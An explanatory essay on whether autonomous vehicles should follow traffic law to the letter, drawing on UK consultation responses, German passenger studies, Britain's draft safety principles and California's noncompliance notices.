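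Respondents disagreed about how to treat the tolerance police allow for speeding. Police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that this margin reflects the accuracy of the equipment and a decision to concentrate on serious offenders, and doesn't give anyone permission to speed. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any margin would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers, but Transport Canada argued that a car travelling much more slowly than those around it can itself contribute to collisions.

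A poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, found that 68% would let an AV exceed the speed limit to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit, and 85% in the interests of safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. The last question was worded on the assumption that speeding would make people safer, which opponents of letting AVs speed deny. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence against the transport scholar Phil Goodwin, who called safe speeding while overtaking a "folk myth".

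The question about edging through pedestrians drew the angriest replies, including one that called it a "crazy question". Charles Fox, who studies the game theory of encounters between AVs and pedestrians, supported edging most strongly. He argued that a car has to pose some small but credible threat to make any progress, much as the crossing game suggests. The Commissions mention a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed driverless minibuses about once every three hours. They also mention crowds gathered around a casualty lying in the road, which ought to worry anyone who wants to build in such a threat.

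A few respondents proposed milder measures. The Freight Transport Association would let a car edge forward among people who were already moving, but not towards people standing still. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested increasingly strident alerts or a spray of water, "for the sake of provoking debate". Many others would hand control to a human on board, which is not possible when a taxi is empty.

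The Commissions write that a majority thought edging was never acceptable if it brought any chance of injury, but they put the number of strong opponents at around 60 out of 125, just under half. Their wording may have increased opposition. It described a pedestrian who "faces some chance of being injured", and few drivers edging out of a car park would describe their own conduct that way.

### Groups that wanted the cars to fit the street

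Many walking and cycling groups objected in general to redesigning streets for AVs. Sustrans, a charity that promotes both walking and cycling, wanted AVs to always stop for people in the road. It opposed new guard rails, fewer crossings and the loss of bus or cycle lanes, and it didn't want pedestrians to have to wear bright clothing or carry a detectable phone. Paths for All, a Scottish walking charity, thought money would almost certainly be better spent on walking and cycling than on adapting streets to AVs. Cycling UK complained that road safety professionals had long preferred to make the most vulnerable people responsible for avoiding danger. Norton's history of jaywalking supports this complaint.

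Some respondents also supported the old remedy of restricting pedestrians. Addison Lee, a minicab company, suggested that impeding an AV might have to become an offence, and the law firm Kennedys noted that the cars could record offenders. Managers of rural rights of way replied that most country roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway. The Commissions thought it unjustified "at this time" to restrict pedestrians to make up for the cars' shortcomings, but would reconsider if the overall benefits of AVs were large enough. Sustrans wanted a firmer promise that pedestrians would not be restricted.

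### Writing the exceptions down

All three questions are about exceptions, which a programmer needs to know in advance. FiveAI, a British developer, therefore asked for a digital highway code that would cover these exceptions, as well as conventions such as when to let another car merge. The Commissions accepted that such a code might be desirable but expected it to be extremely hard to write, because many exceptions are unwritten and depend on drivers' common sense and prosecutors' discretion.

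Even a speed limit is hard to turn into code. In an American experiment that the Commissions describe, researchers recorded a car's speed while someone drove at the limit for just over an hour. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would count the violations. The counts ranged from 0 to 932 because the programmers allowed different margins and differed on when one offence ended and the next began.

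A code could also make rules rigid when they work because they are flexible. The legal scholar Rebecca Williams has warned that rigid policies can crowd out judgement of the particular case, and the Commissions saw a parallel with a car that has too few options. They noticed that road law was already moving from broad standards to precise rules, and expected automated driving to speed this up. A minimum passing distance, for example, gives cyclists a clear rule that a court can enforce. But on a narrow lane, a car that may never pass closer than the minimum could crawl behind a cyclist who has stopped pedalling and is waving it past.

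Precise rules written for AVs could also end up applying to human drivers, who had managed with vaguer ones, because insurers and Transport for London wanted one code for everybody. The law firm Mills & Reeve took the opposite view, saying that making AVs copy human driving was like designing the first cars to act like horses.

The Commissions concluded that nobody could write a precise rule for every situation. They proposed a forum where regulators and developers would discuss how existing rules apply, and suggested additions to the Highway Code for cases where two AVs meet and human drivers would have relied on informal signals. They pointed to Singapore, which in 2019 published guidance that ranks road rules by importance, with safety first and traffic flow second. Such a ranking allows for exceptions in a form that engineers can program. One example in the guidance is crossing double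 white lines to pass an illegally parked car, which is much like the problem that held up 23 Waymos in San Francisco.

### What German drivers asked of the car

An AV's own passengers may object if it keeps to the letter of the law. In *Law and Order* (2024), Stampf, Knuth and colleagues showed 49 Germans videos of a law-abiding AV in three awkward situations and asked what the car should do and what they would do themselves.

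| Situation | Wanted the AV to act differently | Would act differently themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Drives past a friend who is waiting in a no-stopping zone | 17 | 37 |
| Keeps to 60 km/h while others overtake | 10 | 32 |
| Keeps its distance while others cut in | 12 | 35 |

Nearly everyone who would have acted differently would have broken the rule, although three would have left an even bigger gap. So most people wanted the machine to obey laws they would break. Yet in each situation at least half said they would want to take control, and about three quarters said so in the case of the waiting friend. Stampf and colleagues suggest that people want to keep the responsibility for breaking the law. That fits the answers, but the researchers didn't ask for reasons, and some people may just dislike being a passenger.

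In a second study, set in virtual reality, 30 people aged 18 to 34 had to pick up a man from a no-stopping zone. They could stop illegally next to him, or go on to a car park and wait about a minute. Each person did this ten times, sometimes driving and sometimes giving an AV spoken commands. When someone told the AV to stop in the zone, it offered them the controls, asked them to confirm, or refused, depending on the run.

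| Who drove and how the car responded | Illegal stops in 60 runs | Conflict with the car (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, no warning | 52 | 1.80 |
| Participant, with a warning | 47 | 3.24 |
| AV, offered the controls | 41 | 3.15 |
| AV, asked for confirmation | 46 | 3.32 |
| AV, refused | 0 | 3.29 |

The zero in the last row was built into the experiment. The second row shows that people felt about as much conflict when the car they were driving warned them as they did with any of the AVs. The reminder of the law seems to have bothered them, rather than the automation. Trust in the AV that refused was also higher than in ordinary driving (3.87 against 3.44 out of 5). This offers some reassurance to manufacturers that fear refusals will lose them customers, though daily refusals might wear people down, and nobody in the simulator risked a fine or a collision.

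### Stated preferences as evidence

The German survey is a good reason not to treat opinions about AVs as forecasts of behaviour. Most people want law-abiding cars, but many passengers will still make the car stop illegally if it has a steering wheel or takes orders. A planner who knew only about the preference for law-abiding cars would expect too few illegal stops.

Another weakness of the British percentages is that respondents chose to take part. A charity with thousands of members also counts the same as one individual. The 56% who would let an AV onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass is therefore weak evidence of what share of the public agrees. The RAC's sample was much larger but consisted of motorists, who have more to gain from faster traffic than pedestrians do. Hardly anyone who answered in 2018 had ever encountered a driverless car.

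Consultations are good at turning up objections that officials would otherwise miss, such as that a deaf pedestrian may not know why a car is climbing the kerb. One such objection can be enough to change a rule, even if few people raise it. Consultations also show where any rule will meet organised opposition. They can't show that a practice is safe, and even if most drivers favoured edging forward, that wouldn't make it fair to the people in the way.

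### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles and to consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*.

The act requires the principles to aim for AVs that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Law Commissions had earlier put forward three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general. The UK government then consulted on adopting the first standard, which it described as safer than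 the average human driver, and 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

People in six public workshops warmed to the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. Some respondents wanted a higher standard. Others feared that it would delay the cars, and one thought a car that seemed too cautious would provoke aggressive driving around it.

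The department chose to describe behaviour rather than set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain won't have enough AVs for a statistically sound test for some time. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Behaviour is easier to examine before a car goes on sale, but careful drivers don't all behave alike. The New Yorkers who decided who went first without using the official rule weren't necessarily careless, and the phrase "careful and competent" leaves unclear whether an AV should do the same.

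### Five of the ten draft principles

Under Principle 1 of the draft, AVs would be expected to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, explicitly including speed limits. The draft does not allow the margin over the limit that police tolerate, so the answer to the Commissions' second question is no. The principle is also stricter than the law is for human drivers, because AVs would be expected to follow even the Code's advice, such as that on headlight flashing and merging in turn.

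Under Principle 5, AVs should be predictable, which includes "behaving in a way other road users understand" and signalling clearly. An AV that follows unwritten conventions, such as slowing early to show that it is giving way or letting a car out of a side road, breaks no law and is easier for others to understand. The draft doesn't require AVs to be labelled, although respondents had raised the issue in 2018. Some developers feared that people would treat a labelled car differently, while the Driverless Futures research project thought that people had a right to know they were dealing with a machine.

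Under Principle 6, AVs should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Read literally, the principle compares each group's risk with its previous level. If car occupants became 80% safer and pedestrians only 10% safer, the AVs would pass, because no group's risk would have increased. The AVs should fail if pedestrians became less safe while everyone else became safer, although the word "disproportionate" suggests that a small increase in risk might be acceptable.

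Principle 8 requires AVs to detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials. Waymo's recall over hand signals shows why this needs its own principle. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also lists interaction with emergency services among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

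Under Principle 10, human driving data used to judge whether an AV is safe should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". A company therefore couldn't defend a rolling stop by showing that most local drivers do it.

Together these principles allow conventions that fill gaps in the law and rule out those that break it. Letting someone merge is lawful, easy to understand and common among drivers who obey the rules, so it is allowed. Speeding to keep up with traffic may be easy to understand, but it violates principles 1 and 10.

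### Where the principles pull apart

The draft doesn't rank its principles, unlike Singapore's guidance, and in several ordinary situations they point in different directions.

If everyone on a road does 35 mph where the limit is 30, Principle 1 requires the AV to do 30, which the drivers behind may not expect. This conflict is fairly mild, because anyone who has met the car before can predict that it will keep to the limit. The two principles are harder to reconcile when another driver flashes their headlights to let the AV go. That driver expects the AV to go, but under the Code it should ignore the invitation. A sensible AV would treat the flash as a reason to look again and go only if the road is clear, which probably satisfies both principles.

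English courts have held that a constable may tell people to disobey traffic regulations if that is reasonably necessary to protect life or property, so an officer who waves a car through a red light creates less conflict between principles 1 and 8 than it might seem. An ambulance is a harder case because a siren isn't a specific instruction. The Highway Code tells drivers to make way while complying with all traffic signs, and to avoid mounting the kerb. A car that follows this at a red light, with no room to move aside, stays where it is and blocks the ambulance. The car might still mount the kerb as a last resort, since the Code's wording is "avoid" rather than "never", but principle 6 would then matter too because this would put people on the pavement at risk.

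Principle 10 also has a gap, because a filter that keeps law-abiding drivers would keep their bias. The Portland drivers who passed Black pedestrians waiting at the kerb broke no law. Principle 6 might not cover this bias either, since it addresses risk, not waiting time. In 2019, 69 of 115 respondents wanted audits of the data used to train AVs and six said no, though many doubted that audits would work. Testing whether the finished car yields equally to pedestrians of all races would be more direct.

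An AV still has to anticipate bad drivers, so developers should not read principle 10 as a reason to ignore them. The draft covers data used to judge safety, so it seems to leave developers free to use data on lawbreakers to predict how they will drive. A final version could say so explicitly.

The people most exposed to these conflicts had little part in the early work. The department received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, none from a disability group or an academic organisation, according to its summary (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation* (2026). The next day the trade body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which calls the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". As a minister,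 Lightwood had told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the next step depended on the outcome of the consultation. The government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December.

### Traffic notices in California

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has allowed police since July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer who stopped an empty car had no driver to ticket. The Department of Motor Vehicles also receives the notices and can restrict a company's permit.

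This gives police a simple way to enforce something like Britain's principle 1, and it produces a public authority's record of offences that caused no crash. It does much less to enforce principle 5, because an officer can cite an AV for running a stop sign but will rarely find an offence in a car that confuses everyone at a four-way stop by waiting too long. If notices were the only pressure on a company, it would have a reason to make its cars more hesitant. Britain's draft at least treats hard-to-read driving as a safety problem, though it will need annual monitoring that counts such encounters as well as crashes.

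Neither approach transfers easily to software agents. A rule that AVs must obey traffic law relies on a legislature having made that law for everyone on the road. Many of the written rules agents encounter online are terms of service, which one company wrote for its own benefit. Requiring agents always to follow them would settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity in Amazon's favour without consulting customers.
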